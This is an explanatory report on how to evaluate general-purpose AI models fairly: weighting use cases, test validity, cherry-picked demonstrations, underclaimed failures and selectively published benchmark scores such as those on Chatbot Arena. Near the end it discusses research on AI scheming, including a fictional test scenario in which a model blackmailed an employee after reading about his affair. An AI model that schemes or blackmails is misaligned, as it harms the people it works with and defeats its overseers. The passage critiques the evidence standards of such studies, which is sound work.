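# How to evaluate a general-purpose AI model fairly across different uses

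## What it means to ask whether a general-purpose model is good

A general-purpose AI model is meant to serve many unrelated uses, whereas older systems usually had one fixed task. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. Each of them writes software, drafts contracts, summarises research and answers medical questions. Evaluating such a model means giving it work, judging the results and drawing a conclusion from them. Developers do this during training, companies before buying access to a model, and governments when deciding what to regulate.

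Nobody can say whether a general-purpose model is good without specifying for which uses, for whom, under what conditions and by what standard. Such a model has thousands of uses, and no test can include them all. A system that only reads postcodes off envelopes is easy to judge, at least in principle, because the post office can learn most of what it needs from the error rate on a large pile of envelopes.

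People tend to underrate how much a judgement that a model is good depends on the standard applied. Raji and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), borrow the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for sorting irises into species but would be dangerous for sorting edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a study of the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act, makes a similar point about software that detects melanoma. No single metric or threshold can settle whether such software is accurate enough, because the answer depends on its intended purpose and the risks of using it. A missed cancer and a needless biopsy are different harms, so someone has to decide how many needless biopsies are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

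Whether a model is good also depends on who is asking. Of two employers using a model to screen job applications, one may worry most about missing a strong candidate and accept some weak ones getting through, while the other has too many applicants and wants the weak ones removed. The same model, making the same errors, can suit the first employer and fail the second. This example comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. It advises testers to state what they are evaluating for before they build or run anything. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) points out that a measurement that serves one purpose may be inadequate for another. For example, a developer wants a detailed diagnosis of what went wrong, while a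 buyer choosing between two models wants a clear comparison on work like their own.

### The parts of a test

In this report, a use case is a kind of work that a person or organisation wants from the model in a particular setting, such as drafting contracts in a small law firm. A task is one specific piece of work given to a model in a test, such as drafting a lease for a particular shop and landlord on given terms. A model's output varies from one run to the next, so evaluators often repeat the same task several times. The success rate is the share of attempts, on a defined set of tasks, that meet the standard.

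A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The word comes from land surveyors, who cut a horizontal groove into a surface and measured heights from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

The harness is the software around a model in a test, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and sets limits on time or spending. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A success rate therefore measures the two in combination, and the same model can do better or worse in another harness.

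The guide also shows how much an agent's score can depend on the definition of success. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 75 per cent of attempts and gets three attempts. If one success is enough, as when a programmer can discard the failures, the agent passes about 98 per cent of the time. If all three must succeed, as when three customers are each waiting for an answer, it passes about 42 per cent of the time. In another of Anthropic's cases, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while booking a flight in a benchmark. It failed under the scoring rule, though it had found the customer a better solution than the test's designers had planned for.

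### Fitness for a particular user

Once a user has named the use cases and said how much each one matters, the vague question becomes a sum. Fitness is how well a model serves a stated set of use cases, each weighted by its importance to a stated user:

F = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + w3 s3 + ...

Here s1 is the model's success on the first use case, and w1 is that use case's weight in the total judgement. The weights sum to one.

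Suppose two models have success scores out of 100 on three use cases, with all numbers invented for illustration. A software company wants a model mostly for coding, while a consultancy whose business depends on its written reports wants one mostly for drafting.

| Use case | Model A | Model B | Software company's weight | Consultancy's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 70 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
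| Drafting | 60 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Research | 70 | 75 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the software company, model A scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 80, and model B scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 75 = 73. For the consultancy, model A scores 18 + 36 + 14 = 68, and model B scores 14 + 48 + 15 = 77. The software company should buy A and the consultancy should buy B. Both choices are right because the firms agree on the figures in the table but weight them differently.

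If research has a weight of 0.2 and coding has a weight of c, drafting has a weight of 0.8 − c. Model A then scores 62 + 30c and model B scores 79 − 10c. They tie when c is 0.425, so a firm that gives coding more weight than that should prefer model A.

A plain average is the same formula with weights of one third each, and it gives 73.3 for A and 75 for B. That ranking is right for a user who cares equally about all three kinds of work. If the software company relied on it, however, it would choose B, which serves it seven points worse than A.

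### What a score is evidence of

The formula takes the success scores as given, but in practice they are the harder part to determine. An evaluator has to infer "success at drafting" from the number of drafting tasks on which the model met the standard, because nobody can observe it directly.

Psychologists met this problem long before AI researchers did, because personality and intelligence aren't directly observable either. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its results are said to show. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, divides the inference into steps. The evaluator starts with a phenomenon, picks a task to represent it, scores the task with a metric, and makes a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning,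 the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the correct one. The inference can fail at any step. For example, a model may reason correctly but be marked wrong because it wrote its answer in the wrong format, in which case the score partly measures how well the model follows formatting rules.

A test's validity depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. One person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Another concludes that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. The first conclusion is much safer because it is closer to the evidence. On this view, a benchmark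 that fails as a measure of "reasoning" can still be good evidence for a narrower claim, so it is worth keeping. Other specialists treat validity as a property of the test itself. Denny Borsboom and co-authors argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On either view, an evaluator should give readers a reason to believe that the tasks bear on the claim.

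There are several kinds of reasons to consider a test valid, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, warns against treating validity as a single yes or no. For a test of contract drafting, one would ask whether the tasks cover employment contracts as well as leases, whether models that do well on it also do well on other drafting tests, and whether lawyers who use the higher-scoring model find less to correct. Repeatable scores are not a substitute for this evidence, because a drafting test made up entirely of leases could give the same score every time and still be a poor guide to how a model handles anything else.

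### Benchmarks of everything

The makers of some benchmarks, or the people who quote them, treat a high score as progress towards general ability, which is much broader than contract drafting. Raji and colleagues criticize this habit in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, which takes its title from a Sesame Street storybook. In the story, the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of things that can tickle you, a room for carrots, and a hall for tall things. At the end he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

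Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can represent ability in general. Any benchmark is a finite collection that particular people put together at a particular time, under headings they chose. They often included items because those were easy to collect. Adding more categories doesn't help, because the new ones are as arbitrary as the old ones and there is still no list of everything to check them against. Raji and colleagues do accept that benchmarks are useful for well-scoped tasks.

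The argument is strong, but it can't rest only on tests being finite. Pollsters can learn a good deal about millions of voters by questioning a thousand, because the population is defined (everyone entitled to vote) and the sampling method gives each voter a known chance of being included. Models can be tested the same way. If a law firm drafted 3,200 contracts last year and tests a model on 200 of them drawn at random, the model's success rate on the 200 is a sound estimate of its success rate on all 3,200, with an error the firm can calculate. That rate is weaker evidence of how the model would do on next year's contracts, and almost no evidence of how it would do on the firm's tax advice.

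*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and someone has to decide which questions count as similar. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. When NIST analysed results from 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

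What survives of the objection, then, is that "everything" is not a defined population. One serious attempt to define it exists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), took as their population every environment that a computer could simulate, and defined an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance across all of them:

intelligence of agent = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × (performance in that environment)

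K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. This has the same structure as the fitness formula. Some such weighting was unavoidable because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments of unlimited complexity.

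However, the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If this reference machine changes, an environment that needed a long program may need only a short one, and so receive more weight. Legg and Hutter conceded that this can alter how agents compare, though they found that the order of simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) went further and proved that the measure is "entirely subjective". If even mathematically defined weights over all computable environments depend on somebody's choice, there is little hope of finding neutral weights for coding, drafting and research.

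Broad benchmarks are still useful. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that methods that improve results across several benchmarks also tend to help on new, real tasks. Shared tests have also given the field a common measure of progress. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". A user with no information about their own tasks would be foolish to ignore a large gap on a broad benchmark. Keller, Steed and Bergman's NIST research post, *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, lists as an open question how well general scores predict success at a specific job.

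### Three meanings of "fair"

In much writing about AI, "fairness" refers to how a system treats different groups of people. When people argue over a model's test results, they usually use the word to talk about the test, and they use it to make three different demands.

One kind of fairness is equal treatment of the models. The argument for strict equality is that without it nobody can tell what caused a difference in results. If model A has a web browser and model B does not, for example, the gap may be due to the browser. But identical conditions can also favour one model, since the same prompt may suit A better than B. The International Network therefore recommends that evaluators always grade outputs in the same way, but that they decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to whether they want to compare models under fixed conditions or find out the best that each can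 do.

An evaluation must also be relevant to the people who will use the model. A consultancy that wants a model to write reports learns little from a mathematics contest, even one held under perfectly equal conditions. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that an evaluator must first describe the setting and what matters to the people in it, or the test will come to rely on proxies that look rigorous but measure something else. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework takes a similar approach. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. However, the more closely a firm fits a test to its own work, the less useful its results are to others.

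Finally, whoever reports the result should claim no more than the evidence supports. "Model A succeeded on 90 per cent of these coding tasks, at the first attempt, in this harness" may be exactly true. "A is better at coding" is a broader claim, and "A is the better model" is broader still. A small and rather artificial test can be fair in this sense if its author describes it honestly. Exaggerating the result in a headline makes even an excellent test unfair.

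These demands can conflict. A buyer who tries each model inside its maker's own product gets a relevant answer but doesn't compare the models on equal terms, because the products differ in much more than the model. This is a reasonable way to choose a product but a bad way to find out which model is stronger.

Any evaluator has to decide which tasks to use, how to draw the sample, what conditions the models work under, what counts as success and how to combine the results. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks these decisions down further, including who grades the answers and in what order they see them. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks and concluded that no benchmark is neutral, because such technical decisions are also decisions about what matters.

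## How chosen examples of success and failure mislead

Most people first learn about a new model through examples, such as a video of it building a game or a screenshot of it getting simple arithmetic wrong. These posts reach many people who will never read a benchmark. A single example of success or failure can be genuine and still mislead viewers about the model.

A genuine demonstration proves that a model, with a particular prompt and harness, produced a result at least once. But people usually cite it as evidence that the result happens often, that it would happen on other tasks, or that an ordinary user would get it too. One example is weak evidence for any of these claims, and weaker still if the person who published it had many to choose from.

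### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time will fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Anyone who tries it 20 times therefore has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one success to publish. Similarly, a critic who tries a model 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one failure to publish, even if the model fails only 5 per cent of the time. If the success rate is 50 per cent, ten tries will produce at least one success and one failure 99.8 per cent of the time, because the only exceptions are ten successes or ten failures in a row.

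Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that misreads a particular prompt may misread it every time. But someone looking for an example can reword the prompt or change the task. Many people are also looking. If 10,000 users each try a task once, and the model succeeds at it once in a thousand attempts, about ten of them will see it work, and only those ten will have a success to share.

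Choosing an example by its result removes most of the information it provides about a model. Suppose a viewer wants to know whether a model succeeds at a task 10 per cent or 60 per cent of the time. If the developer announces a single attempt in advance and it works, that result is six times as likely from the stronger model as from the weaker one. If the developer makes 20 attempts and shows one that worked, the weaker model had an 88 per cent chance of at least one success and the stronger model was practically certain of one. The success is then only 1.14 times as likely from the stronger model, even though the video could be identical to one of the single attempt.

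Choosing for quality has a similar effect. The best of 20 outputs is on average at about the 95th percentile of what the model produces for that prompt, while a user who runs the prompt once should expect something nearer the middle.

Press coverage of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, includes examples of both failure and success. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* described what Astra did in Minecraft after an exploding monster blew it up. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reported that finishing the puzzle game cost $571. Both reports can be true, and neither gives a success rate for playing games. The potato story is also less damning than it sounds, because Astra got further in that 141-hour test than any other AI system had.

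### Examples from advocates

Google launched its Gemini model in December 2023 with a video in which a person talks to the model while drawing, playing with objects and doing tricks, and Gemini seems to watch and answer aloud in real time. The video had 1.6 million views when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. Google confirmed to the BBC that it had instead given the model still frames and typed prompts.

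The prompts left out of Google's Gemini video matter more than the model's real speed, which was also left out. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, sets out many of these prompts. Before Gemini tracked a ball under three shuffled cups, Google's staff had told it where the ball started, given it a format for recording positions, and worked through two swaps as examples. When Gemini recognised rock, paper, scissors, the prompt had included a hint that it was looking at a game. Gemini also appears in the video to invent a game of guessing countries on a map, but the BBC pointed out that Google's staff had written the rules and supplied examples of a right and a wrong guess.

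Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Google's chatbot, defended the video at a conference, saying that all the prompts and responses were real and that Google had disclosed the shortening, according to Fortune (2023). Oriol Vinyals, a co-lead of Gemini, said the video illustrated what products built on the model "could look like", according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023). Google also deserves some credit for publishing Chen's post at the same time as the video. Chen acknowledged there that Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball, particularly when someone swapped two empty cups, but didn't give a success rate. Google's defence answers the charge that it faked the model's words, but the more serious complaint was that viewers would misjudge the conditions. Some uses need a model that can follow live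 video unprompted, and a model that needs stills, hints and worked examples would not suit them.

By 2026, the favourite demonstration was a video game built from a prompt. Mehta (2026) writes in *Recreating Minecraft is Not a Benchmark* that within an hour of Astra's release, his feed had filled with the same five things, including Minecraft recreated in one prompt and a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. One user posted that copying Nintendo's fighting game Super Smash Bros. had cost about $10 of computing, and suggested that cloning games might soon be cheaper than buying them.

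Haddick (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Lets People Remake Existing Games, But Worse*, wrote that this clone lacked the original's physics and animations, its full gameplay modes, and anything beyond an initial stage. A clone of The Simpsons: Hit and Run had no characters and a car that didn't move properly. In a remake of the shooting game Contra, the heroes seemed immune to enemy fire. Haddick was writing a hostile commentary and could pick her targets, but enthusiasts had chosen these examples to show off. Flaws in examples that advocates chose are better evidence than flaws a critic went looking for, because advocates choose examples that make the model look good.

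The $10 figure is misleading even if it is accurate, because the post compared the price of a playable imitation of one stage with the shop price of a finished game. The poster admitted that the clone was not of full game quality and lacked an online mode and most of the maps. But the claim "it can make Smash Bros. for $10" spreads more easily without those caveats.

Companies' own case studies need the same care. OpenAI's *Playco cut manual fixes 50% prototyping games with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a startup that used the model to build three themed prototypes, most of which worked on the first take. All three grew out of one "grey box", a playable version of a game without its artwork, so Astra already had a working game to build on. Halving manual fixes compared with the previous model is useful to a studio, but it could mean a drop from 40 fixes to 20 or from four to two, and people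 still had to make the remaining fixes.

Some launches pair a demonstration with a measurement. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it showed robots under the model's control solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), it also reported that the model had beaten other leading models, run in the same harness, on RoboDojo, a public benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. The video showed that the model can control a robot at all, and the benchmark was a start on measuring how well it usually does so. (Companies also choose which scores to publish, which is a separate problem.)

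An unrepresentative example does the most damage when people take it as proof that a product works. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that scholars and policymakers tend to assume that AI products do what their sellers claim, and so go straight to asking whether the products are fair or open to misuse. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, one of whom had to file for bankruptcy. New York's transit authority went ahead with a facial recognition pilot despite a reported error rate of 100 per cent. Raji and colleagues sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 into types, including faults in design and engineering and overstated or misrepresented capabilities. They also criticised opponents of AI who repeat the industry's boasts to warn about them, which the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype".

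The 283 cases are themselves selected examples. They come from a database of incidents and controversies and include only those in which the technology failed, so the count can't show what share of AI products fail. It does show that failure is common and serious enough for a buyer to ask for evidence before assuming that a product works.

### Failures of the wrong models

Critics also choose examples selectively. Samuel Bowman, who studies how computers process human language, named this problem in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He uses "underclaiming" to mean implying that the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

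One way to understate what AI can do is to report the failures of old models as failures of the field. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a distracting sentence added to a passage could mislead systems that answered questions about it. The best system they tested fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39 on the harder of their two altered tests. Two years later a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on that test. Yet Bowman found well-cited papers from 2020 that still used the 2017 result as evidence about "current" systems. He also randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed the weaknesses of language models, and found that none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019 and five had studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model that researchers could have run in almost the same way scored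 96 per cent.

A subtler kind of underclaiming comes from adversarial tests, whose makers keep only questions that some chosen model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,900 out of 10,000 questions correctly. It will score zero on a test made of the 100 questions it missed. A much worse model that missed 6,000 would also score zero on a test made of its own errors. Such tests help developers find weaknesses, but as Bowman argued, their absolute scores don't measure ability. He noted that someone could build such a test on which a careful human would score zero, because people often disagree about the right answers to questions about language.

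Bowman called hype a real and harmful problem, but he worried that operators who can see a system working will stop listening to researchers who call it useless, even when the same researchers warn that it is biased. He also worried that society would prepare badly for more capable systems if experts kept understating the present ones. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, adds the more everyday harm that people miss chances to use AI where it would help. His example is using it to bring more people into public debate.

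He proposed that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model. He deliberately left out a matching rule for successes. Developers try to reproduce successes in the next generation of models and remove failures, so reports of failures go out of date faster.

Image generators used to draw hands with too many fingers, and critics made much of this. Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, observe that developers have since fixed the glitch, which undercut the critiques that relied on it. Offert and Dhaliwal are sympathetic to the critics and think that AI's failures go deeper than a handful of examples suggests. But they object to scholarship that rests on one prompt and one answer, because AI systems work by probabilities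 and criticism should take that into account.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known recent dispute over a failure began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

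This study was far more careful than a screenshot, with 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to almost zero past a certain size. Near that point, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning, and many readers took the paper as proof that the models couldn't reason at all.

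In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found that the experimenters had marked models as failing on puzzles that have no solution. One of the puzzles asks for pairs of people to cross a river under certain rules, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Lawsen also pointed to limits on output. The disk puzzle takes 8,191 moves with 13 disks. At about ten tokens per move (a token is a word or part of a word), that comes to some 82,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would solve the disk puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded.

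The reply had weaknesses too. Lawsen admitted running too few trials for a firm result, and conceded that most models had collapsed well before they could have run out of space. Lawsen attributed this to models ending their answers before they had to, and one transcript did show a model cutting its answer short to avoid making it too long. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but kept their main conclusion. They noted that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before space ran out. They rejected the use of programs, as a teacher may forbid calculators in an exam, because the answer was already known and they wanted to test the working.

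A small, constant error rate can explain some of the collapse, because it looks like sudden failure on any task that requires a long perfect sequence. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It will complete 31 moves without an error 73 per cent of the time, 127 moves 28 per cent of the time, 255 moves 8 per cent of the time, and 1,023 moves about once in 30,000 attempts. But a constant error rate can't explain all of the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the 31-move tower and yet failed a river crossing that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that it had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training.

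The results still support a narrower finding, that several models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures when they had to write down every step without tools. This matters for uses with those conditions, but it is weak evidence about how well a model will work for a programmer who lets it write and run code. Shojaee and colleagues also acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a small part of reasoning. Anyone who cites the paper today as evidence of a limit on AI, without mentioning the age of the models, is doing what Bowman warned against.

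### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site listed a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems.

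The work was useful because a model that locates old results saves mathematicians a good deal of time. These results can be hard to find, since they may use different terminology or appear in obscure journals. But finding an existing proof is a different task from inventing one, and Weil's post had presented the model's success at finding proofs as success at inventing them.

Skeptics soon cited the story as evidence that talk of AI doing original mathematics was empty. That inference was also unsound, because a false report that a model solved ten problems shows that the reporting was careless, not what the model or its successors could do. Weil's 2025 post misled those who believed it about what GPT-5 had done, and its collapse led others to conclude wrongly that such results were far away. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, solved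 Erdős problem 728 with little human help. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November, also found with AI. The same month, Mowshowitz reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

### When one case is enough

These later results also show why it would be a mistake to dismiss anecdotes altogether. A single correct proof of an open problem refutes the claim that no AI can produce one, even if the system failed a thousand times first. Mathematicians can check the proof without knowing how many attempts there were. The same is true of any output that someone can verify on its own merits and that chance or copying couldn't plausibly have produced.

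Anecdotes are also valuable for finding rare dangers. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 1 per cent chance of catching it, yet ten million conversations in real use would produce about 100 cases. The first report from a user may be the only warning, and a developer would be reckless to wait for a larger sample before investigating. Security teams apply the same principle in red teaming, where people play the attacker and look for any way in, because a single weakness is enough to justify a repair.

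Examples mislead when people see a model do something and conclude that models tend to do it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's makers don't share, for this mistake. They work at the UK AI Security Institute and want better evidence about scheming because they take the danger seriously. They compare the research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

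A chimpanzee called Washoe famously signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers recorded feats like this without asking how often a chimpanzee's signs would form an apt combination by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for success with his own chimpanzee, Nim, then documented and analysed every interaction between Nim and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published.

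Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on striking cases in studies of scheming. In one fictional scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him. They separate capability (whether a system can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). One transcript can show that a model is able to write a blackmail message. To learn whether models tend to blackmail people, researchers have to count how often it happens, compare that rate with a control scenario that doesn't push the model toward blackmail, and see whether other teams get the same result.

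The two positions conflict less than the debate suggests. One verified case is enough to justify investigating a danger, and often some precaution, before anyone knows how often it occurs. But a regulator can't use that case to judge how large the danger is or whether the next model is safer. Terrace's work also shows a risk in relying on existence proofs, because the apes' signs were real and the claims about them still failed. Even to establish that something happened once, an evaluator has to know what happened and whether somebody was supplying the answer.

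### What a demonstration should disclose

A demonstration is much more useful if its publisher adds a few facts. The most important, and the one publishers most often omit, is how many attempts they made, along with how many succeeded and whether the one shown was the best. Viewers also need the full prompts, including any hints and worked examples, since the Gemini video differed from what Gemini had done by leaving these out. They need to know what people contributed, such as a starting version of the game or repairs along the way, and how the publisher chose the task, especially whether it did so before or after seeing the model do well on it.

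A hobbyist's blog post did better on most of this than Google's video. In *minecraft time with astra*, tegridydev (2026) gave Astra the same Minecraft test they give other models, so the task was not chosen to make Astra look good. The post quotes the exact prompt, lists the settings, and separates the first output from later revisions. The author puts the whole process at about 145 minutes, compared with three to five hours with an earlier model, but warns that these timings are rough and judged by personal taste. The author also published the first version's code, so anyone can check what one prompt produced.

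*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) gives a similarly full account of a much larger feat. Four agents finished the game on its Easy setting, in a randomly generated world, after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They wrote all 2,783 of their programs themselves, using a standard open-source library. The researchers could have stopped the run at any time but never intervened. The agents died 605 times, about once every three minutes. A clip of the final blow against the dragon would have suggested mastery and hidden how much the team relied on persistence. One completed run isn't enough to estimate how often the agents would finish the game, but readers know what happened in this run and under what conditions.

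For a failure, the list should also include Bowman's questions about the age of the model and the design of the test. All of this takes little space, as in "It worked in 3 of 20 attempts with the prompt below, I fixed two bugs by hand, and I try this game on every new model." That sentence gives the reader a rough success rate of 15 per cent instead of a video that could have come from almost any model.

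## How test scores are selected before they are published

Benchmark scores can mislead readers as a lucky video does, even when every published figure is accurate. A benchmark covers hundreds of tasks and counts the failures, but a developer can run the whole benchmark on many versions of a model and publish only the best result. The developer can also choose which benchmarks to report, which rivals to compare the model with, and how to turn the answers into a score.

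### The best of many versions

The same model would have scored slightly higher or lower with other questions or on another run. The standard error measures the typical size of these differences. If a model's true success rate is 70 per cent and a test has 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points.

If a developer tests ten equally good versions and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true level. With a standard error of 2 percentage points, readers would see about 73 per cent instead of 70. The excess grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly.

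| Versions tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.2 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 74.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 74.6 |

These figures assume that luck affects each version's score independently. If all the versions answer the same questions, some of the luck affects them all alike, so the developer gains less by choosing the highest-scoring version.

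Real versions also differ in ability, so the top-scoring version's lead over the average version is only partly luck. If the versions' true abilities vary as much as luck does, half of that lead would disappear in a retest on fresh questions.

Reporting only the best test score can suggest a success even when no real one is possible. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, simulates data that follow a random walk, where no method can beat the guess that nothing will change. An analyst who compared ten models on the test data and reported the best would still have announced a success in 32 per cent of the datasets.

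### Chatbot Arena and "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, later became LMArena and is now just Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that sports rankings also use. It gives each model a strength π and assumes that

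chance that A beats B = πA / (πA + πB)

Beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one. On the published scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the votes that don't end in a tie.

By early 2025 this was the ranking that developers most wanted to top. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on two million of these contests and 243 models, and found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model on the site and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested ten, but no academic lab tested any. Singh and colleagues identified the developers of the anonymous models by asking the models themselves, which is an approximate method. They collected this evidence only from January to March 2025, when Meta was preparing its launch.

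In April 2025 Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but testers noticed that the version in the Arena was not the one Meta had released, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the platform said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". The released model then came 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

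Chance differences among 27 versions are unlikely to explain a fall of 30 places. The larger problem was that Meta had entered a different model from the one people could download. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

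Singh and colleagues measured the benefit of private testing by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated choosing among many versions, but their figures for the gain are inconsistent. The gain is about 100 points from ten versions in a summary box, and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text.

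LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It argues that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise because their error margins overlapped. That is correct, since margins of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of roughly 11, and two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the better of two scores.

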